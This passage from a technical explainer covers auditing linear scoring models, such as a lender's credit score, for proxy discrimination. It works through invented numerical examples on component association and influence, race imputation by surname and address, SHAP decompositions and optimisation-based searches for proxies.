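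An auditor who set ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.1 would find no proxy use by testing each feature separately or by testing the final score. The score's association is lower than that of X₁ + 2X₂ only because W adds unrelated variation. The group averages differ by six points for both the score and X₁ + 2X₂, so W makes the use of group information harder to see without reducing its effect on those averages.

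At those thresholds, an auditor could find proxy use by checking only subsets of whole contributions, since X₁ + 2X₂ reaches both. With ε at 0.8 and δ at 0.25, that check would miss it, because X₁ + 2X₂ has too little association and 2Z has too little influence. But X₁ plus three-quarters of 2X₂ equals 2.5Z − 0.5U, which reaches both thresholds with an association of 0.86 and an influence of 0.29. Because α can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many components, and an auditor needs an optimisation method to search them.

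Multiplying a component's association by its influence shows how much it contributes to the gap. The component's variance cancels out, leaving the square of the component's gap times p(1 − p), divided by the variance of the whole score. The product is 0.16 for 2Z, which corresponds to a gap of four points, and 0.36 for X₁ + 2X₂, which corresponds to the full gap of six points.

### Contributions that cancel

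In the three-feature example, the final score still differs between the groups. A second invented example has no such difference. Z is again −1 or 1 in equal groups, U₁ and U₂ are independent of Z and of each other, and all three have a variance of 1. The features are X₁ = Z + U₁ and X₂ = Z + U₂, and the score is

Ŷ = X₁ − X₂ = U₁ − U₂

The score no longer contains Z, so its association with the group is 0. But the component X₁ has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Z, so its association with Z is 0.5. The score also has a variance of 2, so the influence of X₁ is 1. The other contribution, −X₂, has the same association and influence. The model therefore has proxy use at any ε up to 0.5, whatever the value of δ.

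X₁ has so much influence because of the random replacement. In the original score, both features contain the same person's Z, and the subtraction removes it. After the replacement, X₁ comes from another person, who may belong to the other group, so the two values of Z may not cancel.

Whether an auditor should object to group information that always cancels in the final score is disputed. The definition makes no exception for it.

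### How the test compares with demographic parity

Yeom and colleagues claim that freedom from proxy use is a strictly stronger requirement than demographic parity, which they define for regression as equal average scores. If the averages differ, the whole score has an association above zero. The whole score is itself a component, and its influence is 1, which satisfies every permitted value of δ. A model that violates parity therefore has proxy use for some ε above zero. The reverse is not true, because the cancelling example satisfies parity but still has proxy use.

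The same is true of the invented lender's score after the random correction, which took five points off the scores of 18 members of group B to equalise the averages. If the correction counts as a third term, the variance of the score rises to about 8.3, but the postcode contribution still has an association of 0.36 and its influence falls only to about 0.27.

The claim depends on ε being as small as necessary. An auditor has to choose a particular ε, and a model that passes can still violate parity. With ε at 0.4, the lender's original score has no proxy use, because no component has an association above 0.36, yet the group averages differ by 1.8 points. Even with ε at 0.05, a score with the same variance could pass with a gap of up to 1.1 points.

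The claim also depends on defining parity by averages, and some researchers use a stricter definition. Yeom and Tschantz require every possible output to be equally likely in both groups. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, likewise require the whole distribution of scores to be the same for both groups. Under this definition, a model can violate parity without any proxy use.

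Suppose a score consists of one feature, which is 0 for everyone in group A and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for members of group B. Both groups have an average of 0, so every component has an association of 0 and the model passes at any threshold. But the score reveals everyone's group. A lender that rejected applicants with scores above 0.5 would turn down half of group B and nobody in group A. This disparity is possible because the relationship between the score and the group is nonlinear, even though the model is linear.

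The cancelling example, by contrast, satisfies even the stricter definition, because U₁ − U₂ is independent of the group. If parity means equal distributions, neither requirement implies the other, so an auditor who cares about both has to test for both.

The auditor may not need full equality of distributions. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) describes it as typically too restrictive for regression and proposes requiring equality only at selected quantiles or score cut-offs. If a lender approves or rejects applicants at a fixed score, the simplest version is to compare the groups' approval rates.

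## Choosing the population and measuring the protected attribute

Auditing a linear model requires the model's weights, the features of a sample of people it scores, and each person's protected attribute. The weights and features are enough to measure a component's influence. Measuring the component's association with the protected attribute also requires data on that attribute, which is often the hardest of the three to obtain.

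### Whom to include

Association with a protected attribute depends on the population as well as the model. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a sensitive attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A company markets a hiring model that uses this feature worldwide, but its customers are all in the US, mainly in Georgia, and the model is most popular in Atlanta. The auditor's choice among these populations determines whether the feature looks like a proxy.

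For example, suppose the invented lender expands to a second town of 100 applicants, with 40 members of group A and 10 of group B in the northern postcode, and 10 of group A and 40 of group B in the southern one. The postcode contribution has an association of 0.36 in each town. Across both towns, however, each group has 50 members in the north and 50 in the south, so an audit of the whole region would find an association of 0, although the model penalises most of group B in one town and most of group A in the other.

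A sensible default is to include everyone the model scores during a recent period. In Tschantz's example, this excludes the rest of the world, where nobody uses the model. If the model serves several separate markets, the auditor should also test the large ones individually, since a penalty on group A in one town does not compensate group B in another. Testing every possible subgroup would go too far because, as Tschantz warns, some will show an association by chance. The auditor should write down a short list of populations before calculating anything.

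The sample should include the people the model rejected. Suppose the lender rejects everyone with the maximum score of 7 and keeps records only of the applicants it accepts. The rejected applicants are the 25 northerners who missed two payments, 20 of whom belong to group B. Among the 75 who remain, 20 of the 45 members of group A missed payments, compared with 5 of the 30 members of group B. Missed payments now have an association of 0.08 with the group, although the two are independent among all applicants. The postcode contribution's association with the group falls from 0.36 to 0.33.

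When there are more than two groups, the auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. Comparing Black applicants with white applicants excludes everyone else from the population, while comparing them with all other applicants keeps everyone in it.

### Guessing race from surname and address

US mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, but other lenders generally may not ask for it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the usual substitute, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group:

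1. Look up the surname in a census table that shows the racial breakdown of people with that name. For example, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white.
2. Find the small census area that contains the person's address. For each race, calculate the share of its national population that lives there.
3. For each race, multiply the figure from step 1 by the figure from step 2. Then divide by the total for all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

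As a formula, for race r, surname s and area g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator covers all the races. Suppose 75% of people with a certain surname are white and 25% are Black, and an area contains 1 in every 100,000 white adults and 6 in every 100,000 Black adults (invented figures). The products are 0.75 × 1 for white and 0.25 × 6 for Black, a ratio of 1 to 2, so a person with that surname living in that area has a 67% probability of being Black. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by a similar term for first names. The auditor can use the probabilities directly or label each person with their most likely race.

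The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when relatives live near each other. It also fails when a racial category combines groups with different names and histories. For example, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) notes that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US.

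BISG also assumes that census figures describe the people in the audit, but loan applicants are not representative of the country. McCartan and colleagues advise using the racial makeup of the study population, if known, instead of the national one. The method can also change the sample. The CFPB's version dropped people whose surnames were not in the census table, which covered about 90% of the population.

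### How often the guesses are wrong

Six southern states record voters' self-reported race, so researchers can check guesses of race against these records. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) used BIFSG to guess the race of voters in all six states and calculated the percentage of each group labelled correctly.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
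| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The gap between women and men arises partly because many women take their husband's surname. When Dasanaike left out women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, the gap among Asian voters fell from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

Labelling methods often classify members of minorities as white. In data that Xin and colleagues compiled on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, 74% of the people whom BIFSG labelled Black were Black. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of all Black voters and labelled 32% of them white. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) report in *STRATA* that BISG labelled 28% of non-white voters in three states as white, compared with 18% for a competing method developed by the company they work for. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compares labelling methods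 using data on 267,212 small-business loans. Every method overcounted white owners and undercounted Black ones.

### When the errors hide a proxy

Let G be the guessed attribute, either a label or a probability. Suppose the errors are unrelated to the component, meaning that G and P are uncorrelated within each true group. The component can then differ between the guessed groups only because they contain different proportions of the true groups. In that case, the correlation between P and G is the correlation between P and Z multiplied by the correlation between Z and G. Squaring gives

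Asc(P, G) = Asc(P, Z) × Corr(Z, G)²

If the squared correlation between the true and guessed attributes is 0.6, a component with a true association of 0.08 will have a measured association of 0.048, so an auditor using a threshold of 0.05 would miss it.

A squared correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Chalavadi and colleagues cite a 2018 validation by Voicu on mortgage applications, in which BISG had a correlation with reported race of 0.82 on average and 0.71 for Black applicants, or 0.67 and 0.50 when squared. Labels can be worse than probabilities. The counts that Xin and colleagues published give a squared correlation of only 0.37 between being Black and being labelled Black. With those labels, 0.08 would shrink to 0.03.

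Measured gaps between groups also shrink. In North Carolina, the share of Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than white voters, but McCartan and colleagues found that the most popular BISG-based estimate of this gap was only 24.1 points. Their correction, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, raised the estimate to 48.5 points. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that this correction worked well for gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, but less well for gaps involving Asian borrowers, whose surnames often indicate their family's country of origin.

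### When the errors exaggerate a proxy

The errors become related to the component if the model also uses addresses. Suppose the invented lender's auditor has only postcodes and labels everyone in the north as group B. The labels are right for 80 of the 100 applicants, but they match the postcode perfectly, so the postcode contribution appears to have an association of 1 instead of 0.36. Replacing the labels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would not help, because rescaling a quantity does not change its correlation.

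*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of people belong to one race, and nobody in a poor neighbourhood, where 70% belong to another. The true gap in approval rates between the races is 40 percentage points, but assigning each person the majority race of their neighbourhood gives an estimate of 100 points. Using surnames as well to guess race reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

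Both kinds of distortion appear in the North Carolina data, which Xin and colleagues linked to average car-insurance premiums by ZIP code, age and gender. With self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Wrong labels mix the groups, which alone would have reduced this difference to $1.71. But the measured difference with guessed race was $3.42, because both premiums and errors varied by ZIP code.

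When the model uses addresses, an auditor can guess race from names alone so that the errors depend less on where people live. The guesses are then less accurate, especially for Black applicants. In Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's comparison, ZIP codes identified Black applicants better than surnames did.

Another is to calculate a range. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, prove that two simple estimates enclose the true gap between groups under certain conditions. Applied to a component, their result gives these limits for association, provided that G is an accurate probability:

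Asc(P, G) × Corr(Z, G)² ≤ Asc(P, Z) ≤ Asc(P, G) / Corr(Z, G)²

If the apparent association is 0.048 and the squared correlation is 0.6, the true association is therefore between 0.029 and 0.08. It equals the upper limit when the errors are unrelated to the component. It equals the lower limit when the component depends only on information that went into the guess. The lender's postcode is an example, where multiplying the apparent association of 1 by the squared correlation of 0.36 gives the true association of 0.36.

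The range is valid if two relationships have the same direction: the one between the component and true group membership among people with the same guessed probability, and the one between the component and the guessed probability within each true group. To check this, the auditor needs the true attribute for a small part of the sample, which Elzayn and colleagues suggest getting from a voluntary survey or a match with public records. A match can sometimes replace guessing altogether. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez mention researchers who linked bank records to voter files and credit scores to mortgage data, although privacy rules often prevent this.

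### Chance associations and held-out data

Even when race is recorded without error, a sample will show some association by chance. If the auditor picks one component in advance and it is unrelated to the protected attribute, the squared correlation between the two in a sample of m rows will average 1/(m − 1). With 1,994 rows, that is about 0.0005, which is negligible.

A search is much more vulnerable to chance associations, because it looks for the combination of features that best matches the protected attribute in this particular sample. If a linear fit can give n features any weights, its squared correlation with pure noise averages n/(m − 1) over m rows. One dataset that Yeom and colleagues used has 90 features and 1,994 rows, so the average is 90/1,993, or about 0.045. A search over components will find a smaller association, since each α has to stay between 0 and 1. But 0.045 is close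 to the 0.05 that Yeom and colleagues treat as a reasonable threshold, and to the 0.048 that remained of a true association of 0.08 after the guessing errors.

The remedy, which Datta and colleagues suggest for programs, is to search one random half of the sample and check the findings on the other. For a linear model, the auditor keeps every α unchanged in the second half and reports proxy use only if the component reaches both thresholds there too.

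Splitting the 1,994 rows makes the search noisier, since an unrestricted fit to noise in 997 rows has an average squared correlation of 0.09. But the component is fixed before it is tested on the second half, so the average squared correlation from chance there is only 0.001. This protection weakens if the auditor tries many components on the second half or adjusts a component after seeing the result. Neither half should include the records the lender used to train the model, because the weights may reflect coincidences in those records.

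If a component fails the check, the model may still contain a proxy, since the search may have followed noise and missed a real one. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on one random division. The held-out figure also has a margin of error. An association of 0.05 measured on 997 rows has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.08, so an auditor should include the interval when reporting a result near the threshold.

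## Auditing one feature at a time, and what this misses

Lenders commonly review their features one at a time. Sharma cites research by Black and colleagues, who found that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove strong proxy features. A linear model's score is a sum, so an auditor can put exact numbers on such a review.

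### Splitting the gap between groups

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The gap between two groups' average scores therefore splits into one term per feature:

gap in Ŷ = β₁ × (gap in X₁) + … + βₙ × (gap in Xₙ)

Nothing is left over, however strongly the features correlate with one another. In the invented lender's score, postcode accounts for the whole gap of 1.8 points and missed payments account for none. The example with three features has a gap of six points:

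| Feature | Weight | Gap in the feature | Gap in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| X₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 |

The terms can be positive or negative, so they can offset one another. In the score X₁ − X₂, where each feature contains Z, the terms are +2 and −2. An auditor who looked only at their sum, which is 0, would miss both.

A gap in points does not show how well a contribution predicts a person's group, because contributions may vary far more within each group than between groups. The auditor therefore also calculates each contribution's association and influence. If any contribution reaches both thresholds, the model has proxy use, because a single contribution is a component. If none does, the model may still have proxy use.

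### The same split in SHAP values

Many developers already calculate these terms under another name. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a model's prediction for one person among the features. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the person's features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. It then averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

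In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference. Revealing feature i always moves the prediction by the same amount:

SHAP value of feature i = βᵢ × (Xᵢ − average of Xᵢ)

A feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change variances, covariances or gaps, so the SHAP values have the same association, influence and group gap as the contribution. For the lender's postcode, the SHAP value is 1.5 for northerners and −1.5 for southerners. The average is 0.9 in group B and −0.9 in group A, which gives the same gap of 1.8.

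*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two common versions of SHAP, which differ when features are correlated. The marginal version fills in the unrevealed features with values from randomly chosen people, and the formula above still holds. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the revealed features, and it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, it gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that instead used related measurements such as arm circumference.

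Chen, Covert and colleagues suggest that this sharing of credit may help detect reliance on a protected class. But it can also blur the difference between revealing a group and using it. Suppose the auditor adds group membership to the lender's model as a feature with a weight of zero. The conditional version then assigns 0.9 points of the gap to postcode and 0.9 to the group. The marginal version assigns all 1.8 to postcode, the only one of the two features that the formula uses.

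*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the documentation for Lundberg's SHAP software, applies the split to simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. In one scenario, the simulation lowers women's recorded incomes by random amounts of up to $30,000. Women's predicted risk rises, and the split attributes the gap to reported income. In another, the training data omit some of women's defaults and understate their job histories. These errors push women's scores in opposite directions and leave no measurable gap in the output, but the split shows both effects.

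Splitting the gap by feature cannot show whether the groups really differ in a feature or the data is wrong. The SHAP article points out that reported income would account for the gap in the same way if women really did earn less.

A list of individual feature gaps also contains no information about how features work together. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) observes that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model does not depend on the values of the other features. Two contributions may still reveal the group much better together than separately.

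### Removing traces of the attribute

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, take a different approach, which works even if the auditor cannot see the model's formula. They alter the data to remove traces of an attribute and measure how much worse the model performs:

1. Choose the attribute to remove, such as race.
2. For each other feature, shift the groups' values towards a common distribution. With two groups, someone at the 30th percentile of their own group receives the value halfway between the two groups' 30th percentiles.
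3. Run the original model, without retraining it, on the altered data.
4. Subtract the new accuracy from the old. The difference is the attribute's indirect influence.

In one test, a decision tree used only feature A, while feature B was always twice A. Removing B and the information about it in other features reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to 53%. Scrambling only B would have shown no effect.

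Accuracy can be an erratic measure when the model is poor. On a set of German credit records, it produced a noisy ranking of the features, and partially removing some features made one model of income more accurate. Adler and colleagues therefore also count how many of the model's predictions stay the same. For a decision tree that predicted income, removing race left 92% of predictions unchanged, and removing sex left 87% unchanged.

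For a linear score, this method mostly measures the output's association with the group. In the three-feature example, step 2 changes X₁ from Z + U to U and X₂ from Z − U to −U, so the score loses 3Z. A score has no right or wrong labels, so the average squared change is a natural substitute for accuracy. Here it is 9, or 36% of the score's variance, which equals the whole score's association with the group. For the score X₁ − X₂, the two changes cancel, so the method finds no influence. An auditor who has the weights can learn more by examining the contributions.

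Adler and colleagues acknowledge that altering one feature at a time may not remove all of an attribute's influence. In the earlier proof with three coin flips, for example, Z is 1 when X and Y differ, but neither X nor Y alone is related to Z. The procedure would therefore leave both unchanged, and a program that compared X with Y could still recover Z perfectly. A linear model cannot make that comparison, so auditing it one feature at a time is sometimes sufficient.

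### When the audit is enough

The covariance of a component with the protected attribute is a weighted sum of the features' covariances:

Cov(P, Z) = α₁β₁Cov(X₁, Z) + … + αₙβₙCov(Xₙ, Z)

If every feature with a nonzero weight has zero covariance with Z, every term is zero, so every component also has zero covariance with Z. The model then has no proxy use at any thresholds. Features with a weight of zero don't affect this result, however well they predict group membership.

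In real data, covariances are rarely exactly zero. The individual gaps can still rule out proxy use if they are small enough in total. Add up the positive gaps in the contributions, add up the negative ones separately, and let G be the larger total, ignoring its sign. No component can have a gap larger than G, because each α is between 0 and 1. As shown earlier, a component's association times its influence equals its squared gap times p(1 − p), divided by the variance of the score. Proxy use requires this product to be at least εδ, so the model has none if

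G² × p(1 − p) / Var(Ŷ) < εδ

With two equal groups and both thresholds at 0.05, G has to be less than a tenth of the score's standard deviation. For the lender, that limit is 0.25 points, but its G is 1.8. A model that fails this condition does not necessarily have proxy use, but the auditor then has to consider how the features combine.

### Weak signals that add up

Suppose that Z is −1 or 1 in equal groups, and each feature is Z plus its own independent noise with a variance of 19. Each feature has a variance of 20 and a covariance of 1 with Z, so its association is 1/20 = 0.05. The sum of n such features is nZ plus noise with a variance of 19n. Its association is therefore

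n² / (n² + 19n) = n / (n + 19)

The group signal grows in proportion to the number of features, while the independent noise partly cancels out. The results below are for a model that adds the features with weights of 1.

| Number of features | Association of each feature | Influence of each feature | Association of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.51 |
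| 100 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.84 |

With 20 features and both thresholds at 0.05, no feature reaches the influence threshold. Each accounts for two points of a 40-point gap, so a reviewer could reasonably call every one minor. Yet the association for the score as a whole is ten times the threshold.

The outcome depends on the noise being independent. If all 20 features contained the same noise, they would be copies of one another, and their sum would still have an association of 0.05. Each feature's gap and association would be the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the correlations between the features to tell the two cases apart. A feature-by-feature audit doesn't calculate these correlations.

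Real features fall between these extremes. In Yeom and colleagues' violent-crime model, the strongest association between any single input and race was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for one combination of inputs.

### A feature that sharpens another

A feature can strengthen a proxy without being associated with the group. Yeom and colleagues give an example in which X₂ has zero association with group membership Z, but X₁ + X₂ equals Z. This happens if X₁ = Z + U and X₂ = −U, where U is noise unrelated to Z, because adding X₂ removes the noise from X₁.

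If U has a variance of 24, X₁ has an association of 1/25 = 0.04 with the protected attribute, and X₂ has none. An auditor with a threshold of 0.05 would clear both features, although the score is identical to the protected attribute. Splitting the gap by feature would also make X₂ look harmless, since it assigns two points to X₁ and none to X₂. But removing X₂ from the score would reduce the score's association from 1 to 0.04.

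Such pairs can arise naturally. A customer's spending on a product might depend on their sex and on how much they spend overall. Even if overall spending is unrelated to sex, subtracting a suitable share of it from spending on the product would make the difference between men and women clearer. A model might do this for legitimate reasons, such as measuring a customer's preference for the product.

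Testing the whole score as one more component takes little effort and would catch both this example and the 20 weak features. It can still miss a proxy, because unrelated features can dilute the proxy in the final score, as X₃ does in the three-feature example.

### Newer ways to screen features

Recent screening methods mostly try to improve on correlation as a measure of what a feature reveals. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose separate legal tests for "proxy capacity" and "proxy use", and argue that direct discrimination on the grounds of a protected characteristic requires both. Proxy capacity is the extent to which somebody could reconstruct the protected attribute from a feature. (Their proxy-use test is a legal one, distinct from the definition based on components.)

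Sharma turned the idea of proxy capacity into a statistical test. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the population, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold T, which depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on a required strength of evidence, B:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is the factor by which a region must raise the odds that someone belongs to the group. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would make it much harder to detect proxies for small groups.

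Sharma tested the method on the UCI Adult data, where it identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and several countries of origin as proxies for race. For instance, 95% of the 295 people from the Philippines were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, which averages over the whole population, ranked "United States" above every country the method flagged for that group.

This sensitivity to rare values is useful for linear models too. In one of Sharma's simulations, 1% of people have a characteristic, and about 83% of them belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. The correlation is only 0.16, so the association is about 0.025. Even if everyone with the characteristic belonged to the group, the association would be just 0.04. A linear model could give this feature a large weight and heavily penalize those few people, but an auditor using an association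 threshold of 0.05 would not flag it.

However, the test ignores the model's weights, so it cannot show whether a model uses the information. It also examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass but still reveal the group together. In the example of 20 weak features, if the noise is normally distributed, one group makes up 69% of the top tenth of people on any single feature, well below the 95% threshold, but 99% of the top tenth on the sum of the features. Sharma leaves such combinations to tests for disparate impact, but the CFPB's rule no longer recognises disparate impact in lending, so a lender that did only what the rule requires might never look for them.

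The framework can also adjust a flagged feature by adding a correction calculated from the model's other features. In simulations, every flagged feature passed after adjustment, and the more predictive ones kept between 68% and 90% of the improvement in ranking accuracy they originally provided. But the model still receives the features used to calculate the correction, so subtracting the correction would restore the original feature exactly. The full set of features therefore still predicts group membership just as well, and a flexible enough model could learn to undo the adjustment. Upstart, which employs Sharma, funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

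Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, consider combinations of features, using logic instead of statistics. They explain a decision by finding a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the same decision whatever the person's other features are. They then combine these facts with background rules about which combinations of features occur in people. If everyone who fits the explanation must belong to one group, the explanation counts as a factor of proxy discrimination, even if it doesn't mention the group.

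In Sonna and Grastien's example, a model trained on the German credit records classifies a man, Yahya, as a good risk. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, his marital status (single) and the purpose of the loan (a car). In the data, no woman is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men. Sonna and Grastien nevertheless conclude that the decision was fair, because they can construct a matching explanation that leads to the same result for women who are not single.

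This approach can identify which facts in an individual's case stood in for sex, which a population-wide association cannot do. But it depends on rules without exceptions. A single woman who applied for a car loan would break the rule, and the combination of facts would no longer count as a proxy even if 99% of the people it described were men. Sonna and Grastien present worked examples and leave tests on larger datasets to future work.

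*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) tests all the features together. It compares the distributions of a model's explanations across groups by checking whether a classifier can predict a person's group from them. If the explanations are SHAP values, the classifier can combine a linear model's contributions, so it can detect both the 20 weak features and the pair X₁ and X₂. But an ordinary classifier can give the contributions any weights, so it would identify the groups from the lender's postcode contribution just as well if that contribution were trivially small. To find out how the model itself uses the features, an auditor has to search their combinations while keeping every α between 0 and 1.

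## Searching every component at once

An auditor could search the components on a grid, giving each α the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Eight features give 11⁸, or about 214 million, combinations, and 90 features give more than 10⁹³. Yeom and colleagues use optimisation instead. Their algorithm searches for the most influential component among those with an association of at least ε. If that component's influence is at least δ, it is a proxy. If not, no component reaches both thresholds, and the model has no proxy use.

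### Turning covariances into arrows

The algorithm represents the protected attribute and each contribution as an arrow. Each arrow's length is its quantity's standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between their quantities, so arrows at right angles represent uncorrelated quantities.

To find the arrows, the auditor starts from a table of covariances. In the three-feature example, where the score is X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃, the table is:

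| | Z | X₁ | 2X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 5 | −6 | 0 |
| 2X₂ | 2 | −6 | 20 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The diagonal contains the variances. Factorising the table means finding coordinates for each quantity such that multiplying two sets of coordinates entry by entry, and adding up the products, gives the covariance. One solution is:

- Z = (1, 0, 0)
- X₁ = (1, 2, 0)
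- 2X₂ = (2, −4, 0)
- X₃ = (0, 0, 3.46)

The sum for X₁ and 2X₂, for example, is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−4) + 0 × 0 = −6. In matrix notation, the table equals AᵀA, and the arrows are the columns of A. Statistical software can calculate A with a Cholesky decomposition or a matrix square root. This step also makes the search independent of the number of people in the data. Records of eight features for 290,085 people become nine arrows with nine coordinates each.

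Adding contributions means laying their arrows end to end, and an α below 1 shortens an arrow. The whole score is (3, −2, 3.46), which has a length of 5 and makes an angle of 53° with Z. The score's association is the squared cosine of that angle, 0.36. A component's influence is its squared length divided by the score's squared length of 25.

An association threshold is therefore a limit on the angle. With ε at 0.8, a component's arrow has to be within 27° of Z, and with ε at 0.05, within 77°. The arrows that meet the threshold form a cone around Z and, for components negatively correlated with Z, a mirror-image cone around the opposite direction.

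### The exact problem

Let z be the arrow for the protected attribute and v₁, …, vₙ the arrows for the contributions. Double bars stand for length. The problem is to choose the α values that

maximise ‖p‖², where p = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and ‖p‖ ≤ s × (z · p) / (√ε × ‖z‖)

The last condition is the cone. When s is 1, it requires a correlation with Z of at least √ε, and when s is −1, it requires a correlation of −√ε or below. The whole audit then has five steps:

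1. Using one half of the sample, calculate the covariances of Z and the contributions.
2. Factorise the table to get the arrows.
3. Solve the problem with s = 1, and again with s = −1.
4. Divide each solution's squared length by the variance of the score. If either result is at least δ, the model has proxy use in this half of the sample.
5. Keep the α values fixed and check the component's association and influence in the other half.

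Yeom and colleagues prove that steps 3 and 4 correctly determine whether the model contains a proxy on the data they are applied to, provided the solver finds the true maximum. Any proxy lies in one of the two cones. The solution for that cone has at least as much influence as the proxy, so the solution's influence is also at least δ. Conversely, any solution with an influence of at least δ is a proxy.

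The two signs need separate runs because standard solvers require every mixture of two permitted solutions to be permitted too. A single run covering both cones would violate this requirement. In the earlier score X₁ − X₂, where X₁ = Z + U₁ and X₂ = Z + U₂, the contribution X₁ is in one cone and −X₂ is in the other. Their average, (U₁ − U₂)/2, is unrelated to Z and so is in neither cone.

### Why the true maximum is hard to find

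Each cone on its own is convex, meaning that mixtures of its members stay inside it, but maximising variance over a cone is not a convex problem. Many solvers improve a solution in small steps until no small step helps. This finds the best solution overall in a convex problem, but may find only the best solution nearby when maximising variance.

The score X₁ − X₂ also illustrates this. A component that contains all of X₁ and a share t of −X₂ has an influence of 1 − t + t², which falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0.75 at t = 0.5 and then rises again. With ε at 0.02, the association condition holds for t up to about 0.82, where the influence is 0.85. A solver that started at t = 0.7 and accepted only steps that increased the influence would stop at about 0.82 and miss the component at t = 0, which has an influence of 1.

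The 2023 paper *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* covers closely related problems, in which the variables range from 0 to 1 and there is no cone constraint. According to the paper, these problems are NP-hard when the objective's curvature makes them nonconvex, as it does here. No known method solves every large NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, although small ones may be easy.

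*A method for global minimization of nonconvex quadratic functions* (2026) lists many of the methods that do find the overall optimum. A common approach is branch and bound. The solver divides the range of α values into smaller regions and calculates an upper limit on the influence possible in each. It discards any region whose limit is below the influence of the best component found so far, then divides the remaining regions again. An auditor with eight features could reasonably try this, but with 90 it might take too long.

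### A faster search that can clear a model

Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version that standard software solves quickly. It keeps the same conditions but replaces the squared length of p with a simpler objective:

maximise α₁‖v₁‖ + … + αₙ‖vₙ‖

This adds up the lengths of the shortened arrows instead of measuring the distance from the start of the first to the end of the last. A route is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the sum is never less than ‖p‖. The objective is now linear in the α values, so the problem is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem.

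Squaring the maximum and dividing by the variance of the score gives an upper bound on influence. If the bound is below δ for both signs, the model has no proxy use, by the second theorem of Yeom and colleagues. The approximate search therefore never reports that a model has no proxy when it has one.

A bound of δ or more is inconclusive, because the bound may be much higher than the actual influence. The auditor should calculate the actual influence of the component the search returned. If that influence is at least δ, the component is a proxy. If it is lower, some other component may still be a proxy, and the auditor has to try to solve the exact problem or report that the test was inconclusive.

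These are the results of both searches for the three-feature example:

| ε | Greatest influence | Upper bound from the approximate search | Actual influence of the component it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 4.14 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.69 | 0.52 | 2.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

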